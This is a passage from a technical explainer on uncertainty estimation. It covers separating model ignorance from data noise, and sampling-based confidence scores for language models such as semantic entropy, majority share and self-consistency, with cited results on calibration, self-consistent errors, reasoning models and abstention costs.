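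Paplhám and colleagues also used the true regret to choose images for labelling. On DCIC, with networks trained on one label per image, the median result was 4% worse than with random choice. On APPA-REAL it was 7.5% better than random, but on both collections, choosing by standard scores such as entropy generally worked better. Even a perfect measure of the model's ignorance about an image would therefore be an unreliable guide to which images to label.

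Their data also weaken the argument from correlation. The true aleatoric and epistemic parts correlated at 0.87 on CIFAR-10H and at up to 0.62 on DCIC, because networks make most of their avoidable errors on ambiguous images. A correlation of 0.93 between the estimates may therefore mostly reflect the correlation between the true parts, so it can't prove that a method has failed to separate them.

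A fairer test is whether having two estimates helps. Paplhám and colleagues looked for the best weighted sum of each method's two parts and measured how far it fell short of the optimal trade-offs between coverage, risk and regret, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random. On most datasets a single true score was almost optimal, so the test couldn't show whether separation was useful. On the two exceptions, Pig and Treeversity#6, the typical method's weighted sum had a gap only 4% and 9% smaller than that of its best single estimate, leaving gaps of 0.40 and 0.28. Current methods fail at separation where it could help, though two datasets are little evidence. The "truth" is also only what annotators said, and the regret includes errors from an unsuitable network as well as from missing data.

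### Collecting data or accepting the noise

If a hospital accepts or refers each scan once, at a fixed cost per referral, separating the model's ignorance from noise in the data doesn't change the decision, because only the total uncertainty matters. The distinction matters when the remedies differ. Ignorance can be reduced by labeling more data and retraining, whereas noise requires a sharper scanner, an extra test or a higher tolerance for errors. The distinction also matters if the radiologist who receives a referral could do no better than the network.

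In those cases, the hospital shouldn't decide from expected entropy and mutual information alone. On CIFAR-10, relying on them would have led to the wrong decision when data were scarcest, which is when a team most needs to know whether to collect more. Two direct checks are more reliable.

The hospital can train the network on half of its labels and then on all of them, and compare the errors on the same held-out scans. If the error rate among the most uncertain scans falls from 24% to 18%, more labels will probably keep helping. If it only falls to 23%, more scans of the same kind are not worth adding, although a different kind of scan might still help, as in Young's example of the hidden bit.

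The hospital can also ask three radiologists to read 100 of the uncertain scans independently. Where they disagree, the image is probably the problem, and a sharper scan would help more than another label. Where they agree and the network is wrong, the image contains information that the network has missed. If doubling the labels didn't reduce those errors, the hospital should suspect the network's design or its input resolution before paying for more of the same data.

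## Experiments with language models

The classifiers in the earlier experiments choose from a fixed list of classes, and their samples differ because the dropout mask or the network changes. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from its predicted probabilities. Its answers to the same question can therefore differ even though the weights stay the same.

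A single sampled answer resembles one of the random labels in Gal's thesis, in that it shows which class came up but not how probable the others were. The matching measure is the sampled-label variation ratio. Most papers on language models report one minus this ratio, which is the share of samples that give the most common answer, and often call it agreement or confidence. Replying with the most common answer is a 2023 technique called self-consistency.

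Answers sampled from the same model and prompt all come from one distribution, so their spread reflects total uncertainty. If we treat each answer as a prediction with all its probability on one class, the usual formula for mutual information gives the predictive entropy. The true mutual information is zero, because the weights never changed and the answers therefore contain no disagreement between models. Measuring disagreement requires varying something else, such as the model, the prompt or a clarification of the question.

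### From ten answers to three scores

Suppose we ask a model where the first human heart transplant took place, using two wordings of the question and sampling five answers for each. The correct answer is Cape Town.

| Meaning of the answer | First wording | Second wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Johannesburg | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Pretoria | 0 | 1 | 1 |

1. Group the answers by meaning. "Cape Town" and "It was in Cape Town" belong together because each implies the other. "South Africa" would form its own group, since it doesn't imply Cape Town. A second language model usually does this check.
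2. Find the largest group. Six of the ten answers are Cape Town, so the majority share is 0.6 and the variation ratio is 0.4.
3. Compute the entropy of the group shares (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), which is 1.30 bits. This is the semantic entropy.
4. Compute the entropy for each wording separately, which gives 0 and 1.37 bits, and subtract their average from the total. The mutual information between wording and answer is 1.30 − 0.69 = 0.61 bits.

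Both measures depend heavily on how the answers are grouped. If the six Cape Town answers were worded in three different ways and the three Johannesburg answers in two, exact text matching could give a variation ratio of 0.7 and an entropy of 2.45 bits for the same ten answers.

Five answers per wording are too few to measure mutual information well. If the wording had no effect and the true shares were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate would still average 0.16 bits because of chance differences between the two sets. A result of 0.61 bits therefore suggests that the wording has an effect, but a result of 0.1 bits would not.

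The meaning of the mutual information also depends on what we vary. It measures sensitivity to wording if we rephrase the question, and the ambiguity of the question if we add different clarifications. For example, "When was the first successful transplant?" could refer to a kidney (1954) or a heart (1967). A model that gives the right year for each organ still has a mutual information of 1 bit between clarification and answer. The system should ask the user which organ they mean, because more training data wouldn't help.

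Semantic entropy also dates from 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect confabulations, wrong answers that the model produces arbitrarily, so they tend to change from one draw to the next. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, reports that semantic entropy detected errors better than token-level confidence, and suggests using it as a safety gate in clinics.

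### Majority share against entropy

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared three ways to turn 40 sampled answers into a confidence score. The first was the share of samples giving the most common answer. The second was one minus the entropy, with the entropy divided by its maximum for the number of distinct answers. The third was the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. They tested these on nine datasets of reasoning problems using the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

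| Model | Majority share | Entropy | Gap between top two | Best method without voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 0.216 | 0.220 | 0.215 | 0.384 |

All three scores beat the alternatives, which included the probability of the generated text and the model's stated confidence. The differences among the three are smaller and come partly from their scales. If 36 of 40 answers agree and the other four share a different answer, the majority share is 0.9, the gap is 0.8 and the entropy score is 0.53. If such majorities are right 90% of the time, the Brier scores are 0.09, 0.10 and 0.23, respectively. But with two distinct answers, all three scores rank questions identically, so a team that sets its threshold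 on labelled data would make the same decisions with any of them.

The scale may also explain why entropy did better than the majority share on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. If a model repeats its wrong answers too often, the majority share is too high, and a score that tends to be lower corrects for this. Lyu and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback caused the difference between models, but they had no pair of models that differed only in that training.

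When the samples contain more than two distinct answers, entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, Van Buuren (2026) found a modest benefit from this information. He took 400 questions, each paired with a paragraph containing the answer, removed part of each paragraph, and drew ten short answers per question from GPT-4o-mini. He measured confidence as the share of the most common answer, which is one minus the sampled-label variation ratio. With half of the paragraph remaining, entropy explained 24.3% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.243) and confidence explained 18.6%. The figures were 24.0% and 20.2% with 30% of the text remaining, and 24.9% and 21.2% with 10%.

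Accuracy here means the share of the ten answers that were right, but a system that replies with the majority answer needs an estimate of whether that answer is right. Accuracy is also linked by construction to the majority answer's share. If that share is 0.6, accuracy is 0.6 when the majority answer is right and at most 0.4 when it is wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence for preferring entropy in a referral system, and even the better measure left three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

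In other settings, entropy and the majority share are almost interchangeable. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) followed 300 chains of reasoning, sampled several completions after each step, and tested whether the answers steadily converged. Using the majority share instead of entropy changed the result for only two chains.

Both measures also assume that the answers are independent. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) used a sampling method that repeatedly copies promising partial answers and drops the rest, so many final answers share a beginning and agree partly for that reason. In these runs, answer entropy had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.72 for finding errors, compared with 0.78 to 0.81 for the probability of the returned text.

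### Questions with several right answers

A model asked ten times to name a desert animal could give ten different answers, all correct. The variation ratio would be 0.9 even though the error rate would be zero. Most benchmarks avoid this problem because each question has one right answer.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one so vague that the model should ask for clarification. They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including GPT-4.1, by rejecting the most uncertain answers and measuring how much the quality of the rest improved. On this measure, 0 means no better than random rejection and 1 means perfect rejection.

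| Uncertainty score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus vague questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the generated text | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

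Every score in the table performed worse on questions that could have several answers or none. Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with similarity of meaning, was best on the ordinary questions but not on the others. Semantic entropy declined relatively little, but it was only about 0.01 better than the probability of one generated text, which requires no extra answers. A team with access to token probabilities should therefore test that simpler score before trying repeated sampling.

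Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, reported a much worse failure. They tested whether uncertainty scores could rank questions by the KL divergence between an estimate of the true answer distribution and the model's own, which is the log-loss regret from earlier sections. They computed mutual information by treating three different language models as an ensemble. The table gives the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the higher regret, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

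| Questions | Semantic entropy, six models | Mutual information, three-model ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (one right answer) | 0.73–0.91 | 0.85–0.87 |
| MAQA* (several right answers) | 0.52–0.59 | 0.50–0.51 |
| AmbigQA* (several right answers) | 0.57–0.67 | 0.58–0.60 |

When a question has one right answer, high predictive entropy guarantees high regret. For example, if the model gives every answer a probability of at most 0.6, the regret is at least −log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.74 bits. High mutual information also guarantees high regret, because predictive entropy is always at least as high as mutual information. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low regret on a single question, but Tomov and colleagues proved that confident mistakes must be rare if the model's average loss is low.

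The guarantees no longer hold when a question has several right answers. One of their questions asks for a component of the fire triangle, and their estimate of the true distribution is 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that matches these probabilities has an entropy of 1.58 bits and zero regret. A model that answers "heat" 98% of the time and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.16 bits but a regret of 2.75 bits. Mutual information has the same problem. It reaches its maximum when three models each put all their probability on a different component, even though the average of their predictions is close to the true distribution.

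However, "heat" is a correct answer every time, so the model with the high regret would serve a student who needs one component well. The near-random results therefore don't mean that the scores are useless for avoiding wrong answers. The estimated distributions are also debatable, since Tomov and colleagues derived them from how often facts appear in English Wikipedia. The experiment by Goloburda and colleagues is closer to what an abstaining system needs, because they accepted any valid answer as correct. The scores there were clearly weaker on questions with several right answers but still useful.

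Disagreement among sampled answers to "Which drug should I take for type 2 diabetes?" is hard to interpret because the question has several defensible answers. A team can avoid part of this problem by asking a question with only one, such as "Is metformin a treatment for type 2 diabetes?"

### Errors that every answer repeats

Repeated sampling can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Without the paragraph about an American football game, van Buuren's model consistently expanded "AFC" to a version of "Asian Football Confederation" instead of the correct "American Football Conference", although the question had become ambiguous without that paragraph. The model gave a consistent wrong answer to about 10% of his questions without the accompanying paragraph.

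*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied self-consistent errors on trivia and science questions. An error counted as self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's default answer. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, which selects errors where the sampled answers don't vary in meaning. It is more informative that other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors. The AUROC was 0.46 to 0.63 when using the probability of the text and 0.53 to 0.75 when asking the model whether its answer was true.

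These errors were about as frequent or slightly more frequent in larger models, while other errors became less frequent. Suppose a small model makes 5 self-consistent errors and 25 others per 100 questions, and a larger one makes 5 and 10. The larger model makes half as many errors, but the share of errors that votes can't detect rises from 17% to 33%.

Questions about popular misconceptions are especially difficult. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy with five answers per question on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of such questions, and found an AUROC of 0.58. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.77 to 0.92, but they need labelled examples and access to those activations.

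A second model can help because different models often make different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on a second model's activations as it processed the first model's answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the AUROC for self-consistent errors rose from 0.825 with the model's own activations to 0.879 with both models' activations. The second model's activations alone gave 0.874, so nearly all of the improvement came from using a stronger model, which was ten times larger.

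Predictions can also be sampled by changing the input. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, tested three image-reading models on questions about charts. They either sampled eight answers from one chart or redrew the same data in eight styles and took one answer from each. Redrawing made the majority answer more accurate for all three models, and the share of answers that agreed with the majority was a better guide to whether it was right. Sampling the same chart repeatedly can't reveal a misreading caused by its style.

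They also worked out when a vote threshold can rule out a wrong majority. Suppose the most common wrong answer never has more than 1/L of the total probability of all wrong answers. If the majority answer is wrong, its probability is then at most 1/L, so with enough votes, any majority above 1/L must be right. With L = 2, a majority of 60% is enough. With L = 1, the errors can all be the same, so even a unanimous vote can be wrong.

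On charts where the majority was wrong, the median L ranged from 1.33 to 1.50 across models. A threshold of 67% to 75% would therefore exclude only about half of these errors with certainty. L also depends on the right answer, so a team has to estimate it from labelled questions and hope that new questions are similar.

### Reasoning models

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This makes them more accurate, but also makes their remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights. He drew eight answers per problem on five benchmarks. These are the results for the version with 8 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems:

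| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one answer | 84.4% | 94.8% |
| Accuracy of the majority of eight | 89.4% | 96.4% |
| Chance that two wrong answers match | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| AUROC of the majority share | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| Tokens per answer | 1,200 | 5,251 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often when the model reasoned, in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. The model makes fewer errors when it reasons, so the two sets of wrong answers come from different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the test on problems that produced at least two wrong answers in each mode, and the pattern held in all nine comparisons with enough data. Many of the differences were too uncertain to establish individually, so the evidence is mainly that they all went the same way.

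A low majority share was a good warning of a wrong answer in both modes, though slightly weaker with reasoning on. Reasoning mode was still the better choice here because it left 18 wrong majority answers out of 500, compared with 53 without reasoning. A single answer with reasoning was also more accurate than the majority of eight answers without it, and used 5,251 tokens instead of about 9,600. With a limited budget, it was therefore better to turn reasoning on before sampling several answers.

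Althoubi weighted each vote by signals such as token probability or answer length, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. None was significantly better than a plain majority vote, and the weights changed the outcome in only 1.5% of cases. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the final answer predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. The reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the probability may show only how strongly the reasoning favors that answer.

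Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests limit how well any such signal can separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew 18.1% of the answers, and more than half of its correct responses were lucky guesses. A signal based on the output can't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the best possible AUROC under this assumption is 0.735. The majority share scored 0.605, which is still poor but much closer to this limit than to a perfect score of 1.

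Voting can also make answers worse on hard questions. If the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.5, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over many samples is almost never right. According to Althoubi, Bahuguna found in 2026 that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of GPQA-Diamond questions for one small model and 66% for another.

### Temperature, sample size and tokens

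Sampling temperature is the same divisor as in temperature scaling, but the model applies it before drawing each token. Temperature scaling doesn't change a classifier's votes, because each vote is for the most probable class. A language model's votes are random draws, so changing the temperature changes how often each answer appears. Suppose the model answers with a single token, choosing among three cities with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With many sampled answers, the expected variation ratio falls from 0.40 to 0.22, and entropy falls from 1.30 to 0.86 bits. A system that refers questions with a variation ratio above 0.3 would refer this one at a temperature of 1 and accept it at 0.5.

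Lyu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.4, Tan and colleagues 0.5, Althoubi 0.6 and van Buuren 0.7, so a threshold from one study can't be applied to another. Lyu and colleagues list their use of a single temperature as a limitation. The choice of temperature could affect which of their three scores looks best, because a higher temperature lowers an inflated majority share.

In one study, three to five answers were enough to improve calibration noticeably, and the benefit levelled off at 15 to 20. Each extra answer takes many more tokens when the model reasons. Averaged over Althoubi's benchmarks, a Qwen3 answer took 6,324 tokens with reasoning and 1,405 without, so eight answers with reasoning take about 50,000.

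Stopping early can save some of these tokens without changing any decision. Suppose a system plans eight answers and accepts the majority if at least six agree. It can draw six in parallel, accept if they are unanimous, and refer if no answer has more than three votes. It needs the other two only when an answer has four or five votes. Each answer takes 6,324 tokens, so skipping two saves about 12,600, or a quarter of the total.

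Some methods don't need repeated answers. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) puts the extra computation for semantic entropy at 5 to 10 times that of one answer, and describes probes that estimate it from a model's internal activations in a single run. Measuring the length of one answer takes no extra computation, and length is informative on mathematics because models write more on problems that are hard for them. Its AUROC in Althoubi's study was 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, so it may not work on a new task.

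### Abstaining and passing questions on

A system can reply when the majority share of sampled answers is high enough and otherwise abstain, ask a person or call a stronger model. Using GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, Lyu and colleagues tuned a threshold on one set of problems and used it to separate right from wrong answers on another. On primary-school mathematics, thresholds on the voting scores did more than twice as well as thresholds on the models' stated confidence, by a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. They also replaced the least certain answers with the correct ones to simulate referral to a person who never errs. The voting scores again gave the largest improvement, though a real person would correct fewer errors.

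Accepting only answers with high agreement doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The exact figure is uncertain because Ding used runs submitted by students and had no record of the model versions. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options, and shuffling them lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

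Thresholds also transfer badly between models. Althoubi combined six signals into one confidence score, fitted it on Gemma-3 and applied it to Olmo-3. The calibration error was 34 percentage points, compared with 10 for a score fitted on Olmo-3. The ranking remained useful in most such transfers, so a team that changes its model may be able to keep the score but has to reset the threshold with new labels.

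Passing uncertain questions to a stronger model has to be cheaper than sending it everything. If a cheap answer costs 1, a strong answer costs s, and the system draws k cheap answers and passes on a share r of the questions, the average cost is k + rs. This is below s only if

$$s > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

If a system samples eight answers from the cheap model and passes 30% of questions to the strong model, it saves money only if the strong model costs more than 11 times as much per answer. With three samples, the strong model has to cost more than 4.3 times as much. The same calculation applies to switching on reasoning. With Qwen3's average token counts, eight plain answers use more tokens than one reasoned answer, and three save tokens only if the system uses reasoning on fewer than a third of the questions.

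Accuracy can suffer too, because the system keeps the cheap model's wrong answers when its samples agree on them. In Ding's study, a system that routed questions among three models by confidence scored 0.36, while always using the middle model scored 0.40. A team should therefore compare any voting system with the simplest alternative, giving every question to one better model.
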